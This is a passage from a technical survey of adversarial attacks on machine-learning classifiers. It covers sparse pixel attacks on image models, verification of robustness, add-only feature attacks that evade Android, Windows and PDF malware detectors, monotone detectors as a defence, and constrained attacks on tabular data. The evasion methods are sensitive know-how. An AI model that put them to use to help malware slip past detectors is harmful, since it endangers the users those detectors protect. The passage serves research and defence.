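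GRS standardises the scores and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the standardised score and T sets how closely the draw follows the ranking. For additions it uses T = 4, so a candidate one standard deviation above the mean is only 28% more likely to be drawn than an average one. For removals it uses T = 1, and a pixel whose drop score is one standard deviation below the mean is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. GRS avoids proposing the same pixel twice before it accepts a swap, unless it runs out of pixels.

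The study compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 main settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, with 10,000 steps per attack. The table shows seven of these settings and gives the classifier's robust accuracy in each, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The two classifiers trained against sPGD use different training losses.

| Classifier | Pixels | sPGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
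|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
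| ImageNet, no defence (ResNet-50) | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of the 18 settings. It was stronger by a statistically significant margin in eight of them, and the difference was not significant in the other nine. Sparse-AutoAttack was stronger in the remaining setting, against the Sehwag classifier.

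GRS uses 3 units of computation per step because it runs one forward and one backward pass. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three members of sparse-AutoAttack, but that comparison ran every member on every image, which the ensemble normally avoids. The official Sparse-RS code also took up much of the ensemble's time.

Using the true margin to decide whether to accept a swap mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap, as sPGD does, robust accuracy was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher on the five CIFAR-10 settings tested and 9.1 to 24.0 points higher on ImageNet. This helps explain why sPGD did so badly against classifiers trained on its own attacks, where its gradients were misleading.

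GRS misses some errors that sparse-AutoAttack finds. On the ImageNet XCiT classifier, robust accuracy was 26.4% under GRS and 28.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, but 23.4% when an image had to withstand both.

### Which changed pixels contribute

To test how reliable the gradients were, the same study restored changed pixels one at a time, which the attribution experiments had not done. It stopped a preliminary version of the search just before step 1,000, using images for which the search had not yet fooled the classifier. It then measured how much the margin rose when each changed pixel returned to its original value, and how much it fell when each unchanged pixel took the value that the gradient favoured. The table shows how well the gradient's rankings of the pixels matched the rankings from these measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

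| Classifiers | Ranking of candidates | Ranking of changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| ImageNet, no defence | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sPGD | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |

On the robust ImageNet classifiers, the gradient shows fairly well which changed pixels contribute least to the attack, but it is almost useless for choosing new pixels to change. Changing the pixels it ranks highest can even work against the attack. On two of these classifiers, changing a pixel in the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, according to the gradient, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

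GRS follows the drop scores more closely than the add scores because of these results. Using T = 1 for additions as well raised robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one ImageNet classifier and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

The pattern does not hold for every classifier. On some CIFAR-10 classifiers, the gradient ranks changed pixels no better than it ranks candidates, and on the two trained against sPGD, it tends to rank both in the wrong order. GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on one of those two, and the study does not establish why.

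Contributions were close to additive for single swaps. A swap's effect correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the summed effects of its addition and its removal. Larger groups of pixels could still interact. The measurements also come from attacks that had not yet succeeded, so they don't show how many pixels the attacker could restore in a finished perturbation and still cause the error.

### Proving that no few-pixel attack exists

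An exact check must cover every subset of pixels and every value those pixels could take. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this without testing the subsets one by one. Its verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the margin within a chosen set of perturbations, then finds the function's lowest value by sorting the pixels' contributions, as for a linear classifier. If that value is positive, the whole set is safe; otherwise, the verifier splits the set and tries again.

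Suppose the linear function equals 1.0 on the original image, and changing pixels A, B, C and D can lower it by at most 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. With a budget of two pixels, the largest fall is 1.1, so the check is inconclusive. The verifier can split the problem by requiring a particular pixel to be in the changed set. The largest fall is 0.8 if the set includes C and 0.7 if it includes D, so all sets that contain either pixel are safe, and only the pair A and B remains to be checked. In practice, each split can also make the linear function more accurate.

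FocusBranch can also split sets using a covering design. This is a collection of smaller sets chosen so that every possible combination lies in at least one of them. For example, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} together contain all six pairs from {1, 3, 7, 8}, so three checks can replace six. Before it starts, FocusBranch samples some sets to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest. If a single set of pixels remains undecided after all the splitting, it uses a mixed-integer solver. Only 7.4% of the successful proofs required the solver.

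Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, most of them on greyscale images of digits or clothing. They gave each proof up to 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network, on a server with four H100 graphics processors. The table covers the 11 networks tested at every budget, with 100 images each. An image counts as having a known error if the network misclassifies it unchanged, or if σ-zero or a verifier found a successful attack within the budget.

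| Changed pixels | Images with no known error (of 1,100) | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 279 |

When an attack may change three pixels, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so true robust accuracy across these networks is exactly 85.5%. At six pixels, it could be between 33.4% and 58.7%, because the verifier ran out of time on the undecided images. The gap between the bounds varies widely between networks. For one network trained on clothing images, 47 of 100 images had no known error at six pixels, but the verifier proved only four of them robust.

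At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 images robust, and the strongest earlier verifier proved 375. Part of this lead comes from checking many sets at once on the graphics processors. Deng and colleagues turned off parallel processing in both verifiers and tested budgets of five and six pixels, plus a budget of three pixels on the two remaining networks. In these tests, FocusBranch proved 432 images robust and the earlier verifier proved 352.

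Verification is still limited to much smaller classifiers and pixel budgets than those in the attack benchmarks. The largest network that Deng and colleagues tested had 34,688 neurons. On that network and on their only CIFAR-10 network, they tested budgets of at most three pixels, on at most ten images. Only the upper bounds from attacks are available for the much larger CIFAR-10 classifiers that GRS attacked with a budget of 20 pixels.

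A proof of robustness also depends on correct software. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, reported some images as robust even though successful attacks within the budget were already known. The library's mathematics was sound, but its ℓ0 code assumed that every input value lay between 0 and 1, and some of the networks used a different scale.

### Size, visibility and measured robustness

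A sparse perturbation can be very large in other norms. Changing 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image across their full range gives an ℓ1 size of 60, an ℓ2 size of about 7.7 and an ℓ∞ size of 1, while the standard budgets are 12, 0.5 and 8/255. Robustness at those budgets therefore guarantees very little against a 20-pixel attack.

An attacker who must also keep each change small has to change more features. Imtiaz and colleagues measured this trade-off with targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier whose inputs have 268,203 colour values. The table shows how often SAIF reached a randomly chosen target class. Dashes mark untested combinations.

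| Largest change allowed | 100 values | 200 values | 1,000 values | 2,000 values | 5,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 grey levels (no cap) | 56.0% | 84.0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 100 grey levels | 21.7% | 66.3% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 10 grey levels | – | – | 14.3% | 44.8% | 100% |

An attack that could change 200 values by up to 100 grey levels each succeeded in 66.3% of cases. One that could change 2,000 values by up to 10 levels each, for the same maximum total, succeeded in 44.8%, so concentrating the change helped somewhat. These rates reflect only what the search found. A rival attack in the same study reached the target in 9% of cases when it could change 100 values by up to 100 grey levels each, but never when the cap on each change was removed, which is another sign of a weak search.

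A perturbation that changes only a few pixels can still be easy to see. GRS and Sparse-RS set every colour value of a changed pixel to 0 or 1, so the pixel becomes black, white or one of six fully saturated colours. Modas and colleagues note that sparse perturbations are often quite perceptible for this reason, and SparseFool can limit how much each pixel changes. Imtiaz and colleagues call SAIF's perturbations highly imperceptible, but success rates don't measure whether people notice the changes.

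Changing a tiny share of the pixels is enough to make most classifiers fail. The next table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet, counting an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both sparse-AutoAttack and GRS. The largest budget, 100 pixels, is 0.2% of the image.

| Classifier | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
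| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Salman) | 16.9% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| XCiT, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 42.9% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks made little difference for the ResNet-50. The XCiT classifier did much better, but it also has a different design.

The way a study counts features can also change which attack looks strongest. Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero beat Sparse-RS and sPGD in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the GRS study, σ-zero failed on 19% to 37% of images across nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, between 2.6 and 5.7 times as many as sparse-AutoAttack. But Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and gave σ-zero and sPGD 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000, whereas the GRS study counted pixels and gave each of these attacks 10,000 steps. σ-zero minimises the number of changed values, so it treats three changes in one pixel the same as three changes in different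 pixels, which puts it at a disadvantage when the budget counts pixels.

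## Attacks that may change features in only one direction

Some attackers can raise features but not lower them. Adding content to a malicious file is usually easier than removing it, because the file may need the removed part to work. Similarly, a projector can add light to parts of an object but cannot take light away. A norm does not capture this difference, because the perturbations (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0) have the same norm.

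A sign restriction limits the direction in which an attack may change each feature, in addition to the limits set by the perturbation budget and the valid range. An add-only attack requires δᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature i, and a remove-only attack requires δᵢ ≤ 0. The restriction can also vary by feature, so that some features may only increase, some may only decrease and others may do either.

### The effect on a linear classifier

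The earlier linear classifier has weights (3, −2, 1, 0) and gives the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 1.2, which the attacker wants to lower to zero. Raising the first or third feature would increase the score. An attacker who can only increase features can lower the score only by raising the second feature, which has a negative weight.

For any sign restriction, let aᵢ be the largest drop in the score that the attacker can cause by moving feature i one unit in an allowed direction.

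| Allowed change | aᵢ |
|---|---|
| up or down | absolute value of wᵢ |
| up only | max(−wᵢ, 0) |
| down only | max(wᵢ, 0) |
| none | 0 |

The score falls by at most the sum of aᵢ|δᵢ|, which by Hölder's inequality is at most ‖a‖_q · ‖δ‖_p. A successful perturbation therefore has size at least m/‖a‖_q, where m is the original score. The attacker achieves this minimum size by using the formula for the unrestricted attack with aᵢ in place of |wᵢ| and moving each feature in its allowed direction.

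For the add-only attack, a = (0, 2, 0, 0). Every norm of this vector is 2, so the smallest attack has size 1.2/2 = 0.6 in every norm and raises the second feature from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Norm | Unrestricted | Add-only | Remove-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The remove-only restriction does not affect the ℓ1 attacker, whose best unrestricted attack already consists of lowering the first feature.

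Add-only attacks are this much harder here because only one weight is negative. An even split between positive and negative weights is more typical of image data. If the 784-pixel classifier from the earlier example, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, has such a split and the budget is 0.25, the add-only restriction reduces the largest fall in its score from 19.6 to 9.8 under ℓ∞ and from 0.7 to 0.5 under ℓ2. Under ℓ1 the fall stays at 0.025, because the attacker needs only one pixel with a negative weight.

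The valid range can rule out an add-only attack at any budget. Adding can lower the score by at most the sum of aᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 in the four-feature example. If the second feature had started at 0.5 and the score were still 1.2, adding could lower the score by only 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the attack would fail. If no weight is negative, a is zero and no add-only attack exists, whatever the range.

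### Gradient attacks that respect the sign

An attacker can restrict projected gradient descent to nonnegative changes by setting every negative change to zero and then projecting onto the norm ball. The order matters because projecting first can leave part of the budget unused. For example, with the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, removing the negative change first gives (0.3, 0, 0), which projection shrinks to (0.1, 0, 0). Projecting first gives (0.06, −0.08, 0), and removing the negative change then leaves (0.06, 0, 0), with 40% of the budget unused.

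The attacker can also clip the gradient, ignoring any part of the step that would lower a feature, so the perturbation can never become negative. But this also stops a feature from coming back down after an overshoot, which the restriction would allow. In the earlier one-feature example, where a step of 0.1 overshoots the error and lands on 0.2, a search with projection can return to 0.15 once it uses smaller steps, but a search with a clipped gradient stays at 0.2 unless it restarts from an earlier point.

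A softer method is to penalize negative changes. The attacker adds c · Σ max(−δᵢ, 0) to the objective and removes any remaining negative changes at the end. If c is too small, the search uses its budget on decreases that are later removed. Suppose the attacker in the four-feature example has an ℓ1 budget of 0.6, which is just enough for an add-only attack, and sets c to 0.5. Lowering the first feature then improves the objective by 2.5 per unit, compared with 2 for raising the second. The search lowers the first feature to zero, which leaves only 0.1 for the second. After the decrease is removed, the score is still 1.0. With c above 1, the search uses the whole budget on the second feature and succeeds. A penalty on the squares of the negative changes usually leaves some small ones in place, because a tiny decrease adds almost nothing to the penalty.

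### Perturbations made of light

Light from a projector can raise a colour value no higher than 1, so it cannot change a pixel that is already white. If half of the 392 helpful pixels in the 784-pixel example were white, the largest fall under the ℓ∞ budget would drop from 9.8 to 4.9. In images of white digits on a black background, an add-only attacker can change most of the pixels, but a remove-only attacker can change only the strokes.

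These calculations simplify by treating added light as added pixel value. A camera with automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture when part of the scene becomes brighter, so some pixel values can fall even though the attacker only added light.

No image classifier can protect all its classes against unlimited added light. Enough light turns every image completely white, and the classifier gives the white image a single label. Every image with a different label therefore has an add-only attack. Such an attack would also hide the picture from a human viewer, so images still need a budget.

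A malware detector is easier to defend because only one class needs protection. Its designer can make sure that an input with every feature present is classified as malicious. Adding features might then make a legitimate file look malicious, but the author of a legitimate program has no reason to add them.

### Add-only attacks on yes-or-no features

Malware detectors often use features that record, as 1 or 0, whether a file contains a certain item, such as a request for permission to use the camera. An add-only attacker can change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse. Since every change has size 1, the ℓ0 and ℓ1 sizes of the perturbation both equal the number of added features, and an ℓ∞ limit either rules out all changes or allows any number of them.

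Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, tested this kind of attack on neural networks trained to detect Android malware. Their dataset had 545,333 features and 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. The attacker could add up to 20 features, all from the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and permissions. At each step, the attack used the gradient to find and add the absent feature that most favoured the "legitimate" label. Depending on the network, it fooled the detector on 35% to 84% of the malware previously caught, adding 10.5 to 17.8 features on average.

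Grosse and colleagues then trained networks on manifest features alone, to see whether fewer features would make the detector more robust. The attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. This makes sense because the smaller detector no longer used the features that the attacker could not change.

When an attacker can add features but not remove them, the number of possible perturbations depends on how many features the original lacks. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines the feasible set as all binary vectors that keep every feature of the original. If the detector uses d features and the file has k of them, the set has 2^(d − k) members, including the original. A file with the features (1, 0, 0) has four possible versions, and one with (0, 1, 1) has two. The paper's detector recorded which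 of 22,761 Windows functions a program calls, so a program that calls 100 of them has 2^22,661 possible versions, a number with more than 6,800 digits.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared several ways to search this set. Two of their attacks treat the features as continuous, run a gradient attack, and round the result to 0 or 1, using either a fixed threshold or random ones. They also put back any original feature that the search removed. The table gives the share of 3,800 malicious test files that each network labelled legitimate. The last two attacks add features one at a time.

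| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Single-feature ascent | Grosse's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Against fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Against random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |

Training against random rounding worked best, but it raised the share of legitimate files labelled malicious from 8.2% to 11.8%. The network trained against fixed rounding resisted nearly all attacks of that kind but almost none of Grosse's, so resisting the attack used in training is poor evidence of robustness.

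Single-feature ascent may have done poorly on the ordinary network because of how it handles the sign restriction. As Al-Dujaili and colleagues define it, the attack picks the feature whose change looks most promising, even if that change is a forbidden removal. It then restores the removed feature, which puts it back where it started, and picks the same feature again. Grosse's attack considers only absent features, so it cannot get stuck this way.

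### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier has a score g that never falls when a feature rises. If every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, then g(x′) ≥ g(x).

Add-only attacks cannot evade a classifier whose score g never decreases when a feature increases. When δ ≥ 0, every feature of x + δ is at least as large as in x, so g(x + δ) ≥ g(x), and a malicious file with a positive score keeps a positive score. This holds however much the attacker adds, because the proof does not depend on a norm or a budget.

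A linear classifier or a network with ReLU units is monotone if none of its weights are negative. In such a network, raising a feature cannot lower the output of any unit in the first layer, so it cannot lower the output of any unit in the second, and so on up to the score.

If only the output weights of a neural network are non-negative, increasing a feature can still lower the score. For example, the output of a hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) falls when x rises, and if its output weight is positive, the score falls too. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested this restriction on a neural network that detects Android malware, and compared it with making all the weights non-negative. An attacker with full knowledge evaded the detector every time when only the output weights were non-negative, and never when all the weights were.

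The guarantee also requires that adding content cannot lower any feature. Suppose a feature records the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value, and 20 of 100 bytes have it. If an attacker adds 100 bytes with other values, the share falls from 20% to 10%, and a monotone detector may give the file a lower score. Counts and yes-or-no features don't have this problem.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness for any set of transformations that an attacker can apply to a program. A detector is robust if none of these transformations can change its decision from "malicious" to "legitimate". The paper proves that a monotone classifier is robust if no transformation lowers any of its features.

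They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone function of some new set of features computed from the original ones. As stated, this result is weaker than it sounds, because it holds for every detector, robust or not. The new feature can be the detector's own score, and a score is a monotone function of itself.

The converse becomes informative if it also requires that the attacker cannot lower the new features. This stronger version holds for the detector's decisions. Let the new feature be 1 if the detector labels a program malicious and 0 otherwise. Robustness means that no transformation can turn the 1 into a 0, so the attacker cannot lower this feature. The decision is also a monotone function of it.

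The score doesn't have to be monotone. Suppose a detector with a single feature x gives a score of −1 when x is below 0.3, 2 when x is between 0.3 and 0.6, and 1 when x is higher. The score falls at 0.6, but no increase in x can turn a malicious label into a legitimate one. Herzog and colleagues describe monotonicity as necessary for robustness to additions, which is true of the decision but not of the score. The theorem also doesn't help a designer find good features, because the proof uses a feature that already gives the answer.

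### What the guarantee costs

A monotone detector cannot use the presence of a feature as evidence that a file is legitimate. Suppose all malicious files and some legitimate ones have feature A, and the legitimate ones that have A also have feature B. An ordinary detector can learn to flag files that have A but not B. A monotone detector that flags a file with only A must also flag a file with both. In general, if a legitimate file has all the features of a malicious file and more, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious file without also flagging the legitimate one.

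The first monotone malware detectors were less accurate for this reason. In 2018, Incer and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on yes-or-no features of Windows programs. According to Herzog and colleagues, the detection rate fell by about 13%, which Incer and colleagues regarded as the tradeoff for security. In the same year, Fleshman and colleagues restricted linear models and neural networks to non-negative weights. Herzog and colleagues report that the restriction stopped all evasions of the linear models and nearly all evasions of the network.

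Gimenez and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with two sets of Windows features. One was EMBER, a standard set with several thousand features. The other had 40 features, chosen because an attacker without the program's source code would find their values hard to reduce. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random legitimate one. For robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 correctly detected malicious files and counted the files on which every attack failed.

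| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Robust, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robust, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone detectors were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones. An attacker can lower some EMBER features, such as the share of each byte value, by adding content, so the guarantee does not apply.

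On the 40 features, the guarantee applies, so no add-only attack can evade the monotone versions, but their AUC is 16 to 21 points lower. The ordinary neural network was far more accurate and also withstood every attack. However, the attacks used only the detector's outputs and were limited to 60 seconds each, so a stronger attack might have evaded the network.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback with a new design called MalSets. A language model first converts each of an app's features, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers. A small network then turns each list into 200 values. For each position, the detector keeps the largest value that any feature produces, and a linear layer with non-negative weights combines these maxima into a score.

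Suppose there are two positions, and an app's two features produce (2, 0) and (0, 1). The maximum at each position gives (2, 1). If an attacker adds a feature that produces (1, 3), the maxima become (2, 3). With final weights of 1 and 0.5, the score rises from 2.5 to 3.5. With final weights of 1 and −1, the score would fall from 1 to −1 and the attack would succeed. Adding features can never lower a maximum, so only the final weights must be non-negative, and the network that processes each feature can have weights of either sign.

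The researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining them every month on 400 newly labelled apps. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. Their strongest attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 fragments of code. The researchers had computed the fragments' effects on the features in advance.

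| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Relative loss | Strongest attack, ordinary | Strongest attack, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The F1 scores are more informative. MalSets was much more accurate than the other monotone detectors and slightly more accurate than the ordinary neural network, mostly because it started from a higher F1 score. Its relative loss was close to the linear detector's, but it lost more F1 points (9.7 against 6.9).

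Using more features also helps a monotone detector, because it is then less likely that some legitimate app has all the features of a malicious one. Herzog and colleagues appear to find this overlap for 32% of malware when a detector uses 10,000 selected features, but for only 3% when it uses all of them.

Whether the guarantee justifies a lower F1 score depends on how often attackers use add-only attacks. Without attacks, the ordinary version of MalSets scores 9.7 points higher. In a test where the attacker modified every malicious app and the detectors learned from the modified apps each month, the ordinary version's F1 score fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases.

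### When the attacker can also delete

A monotone detector gives no guarantee against deletion. If an attacker can both add and delete, the additions do not lower the score. Cancelling all the increases in a successful perturbation leaves every feature the same or lower, so the score does not rise and the attack still succeeds. Additions can only help in practice by keeping the file working after a deletion.

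Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measured this weakness. Their detectors used 3,514 yes-or-no features describing the structure of a PDF file, grouped into 42 sections. The researchers limited how many sections an attacker could change, rather than how many features. An attacker restricted to one section may still have many options, because the largest has 1,195 features.

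One method trains networks to resist added features, deleted features or both by computing a bound on the worst possible output. For an add-only attack, it lets every absent feature take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps every present feature at 1. It then computes a lower bound on the score, layer by layer. If that bound still gives the label "malicious", no allowed addition can evade the detector.

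The next table gives the share of malicious test files for which Chen and colleagues proved that no allowed change evades detection. The test set had 3,416 malicious files, although one caption in the paper gives 3,461. The monotone detector is made of 1,000 boosted trees.

| Detector | False alarms | Add in one section | Add anywhere | Delete in one section | Delete in two sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
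| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Network trained on one-section changes | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| The same, also trained on additions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

The ordinary network and the monotone trees have opposite weaknesses. For the monotone trees, deleting a whole section is always at least as damaging as deleting part of it, so Chen and colleagues only had to test whole sections to get the deletion figures. The bounds for the networks are less exact, and a failed proof does not show that an attack exists. But a gradient attack that could add features in one section did fool the ordinary network on every file, so the 0% figure for that case is correct.

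Guaranteeing protection against additions anywhere raised the false-alarm rate to nearly 2%, whether the guarantee came from monotone trees or from the training method. The increase therefore seems to be due more to the guarantee than to the type of detector.

Chen and colleagues also trained a network on attacked examples without computing bounds. Under a gradient attack, it still detected 84.6% of the files when the attacker could add features in one section, and 94.7% when the attacker could add them anywhere. An attacker who can add features anywhere can also make every change allowed in one section, so a perfect search would evade detection at least as often. The 94.7% figure must therefore overestimate robustness by at least 10 points.

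The deletion results partly exaggerate the danger, because many of the deletions would stop the malware from working. An exact solver evaded all the monotone detectors on every test file by changing at most 15 features, but none of the resulting files was still malicious. Chen and colleagues also ran searches that checked whether each altered file remained malicious, and these evaded a monotone detector with 100 trees on every file by changing at most 10 features. The network trained on one-section changes failed only after at least 159 features had changed. The network trained on both one-section changes and additions anywhere still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of searching. The searches differed between detectors, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 10 and 159 is large.

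Some deletions are predictable enough for a monotone detector to handle. Suppose an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one. The first call's count falls and the second's rises, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. The replacement therefore does not affect a monotone detector that uses the sum instead of the separate counts.

Gimenez and colleagues built a detector called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and training aims to keep every change seen in the examples from lowering these sums. The remaining layers are monotone. If training achieves this, each transformation always changes the features in the same way, and the examples cover all the transformations, no sequence of them can lower the score, because their effects on each sum add up. On the EMBER features, ERDALT withstood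 the attacks on 96.0% of files with an AUC of 93.0%, compared with 71.5% and 87.4% for the monotone network without the first layer. Attacks succeeded on the remaining 4% of files, so training had not met all the conditions of the proof.

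## Attacks on data with fixed, linked and unequally scaled features

In a table of loans or a log of network traffic, most records inside a norm ball could not exist. Suppose a lender stores four features for each application, and an attacker changes each by 1.

| Feature | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $100 | $99 |
| Duration | 12 months | 13 months |
| Total repaid | $1,200 | $1,201 |
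| Past defaults | 2 | 1 |

The perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 1, but the altered record is impossible. An applicant cannot erase a past default, and the total should be 99 × 13 = $1,287. The units also differ, so a change of 1 is 8% of the duration but less than 0.1% of the total. If all values are whole numbers, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows 81 records, of which only the original is valid.

### Masks, relations and weighted norms

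With these restrictions, the fixed-budget problem becomes

minimise m(x + δ) subject to

- δᵢ = 0 for every fixed feature i,
- h(x + δ) = 0 and g(x + δ) ≤ 0,
- ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε.

The attack enforces the first line by multiplying every step by a mask, a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each fixed one. The functions h and g express relations between features. In the loan example, h is the total minus the product of the payment and the duration. An inequality can require that an applicant have no more open accounts than accounts in total, or that a feature only increase.

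The matrix Ω sets the scale of each feature. Suppose it divides changes in the payment by 50, in the duration by 6 and in the total by 600. The valid record with a payment of $95, a duration of 13 months and a total of $1,235 is then at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/6 from the original, compared with 35 in raw units. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) instead measures changes to network traffic on a standardised logarithmic scale, where a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature.

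For a linear classifier and a diagonal Ω, the dual-norm formula still works after dividing each weight by the matching entry of Ω. In the earlier four-feature example, an entry of 0.5 lets the second feature move twice as far as the others. The division changes the weights from (3, −2, 1, 0) to (3, −4, 1, 0), and the smallest ℓ∞ attack falls from 0.2 to 1.2/8 = 0.15.

Ω can also describe how features vary together. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring a perturbation by its Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although both perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of 1.41. This measure penalises perturbations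 that break a relation between features but does not forbid them, so a total that is wrong by one dollar may still be within the limit.

### Penalties and repairs

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) turns written constraints into penalties. The penalty for a ≤ b is max(0, a − b), and the penalty for a = b is |a − b|. If two constraints must both hold, the penalty is the sum of their penalties, and if either is enough, it is the smaller of the two. Its attack, C-PGD, runs PGD on the training loss minus the sum of the penalties. Every penalty has the same fixed weight, which may be too small to prevent violations.

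A repair replaces an invalid record with a valid one after each step. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, recompute a loan's monthly instalment from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the duration t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack step raises the loan to $10,500, the repair sets the instalment to $348.75, regardless of the value the step gave it. For a category such as card type, encoded as several yes-or-no features, the repair sets the largest of these features to 1 and the rest to 0.

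Repairs can undo a perturbation or push it outside the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the value for the original card type can fall only to 0.9 and the value for another type can rise only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original type. *FraudBench* recomputes the instalment after enforcing the budget, so the final instalment can lie outside the budget.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

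Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that fools the classifier and satisfies every constraint g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j. They treat the error itself as one more constraint. Their attack, CAP, minimises

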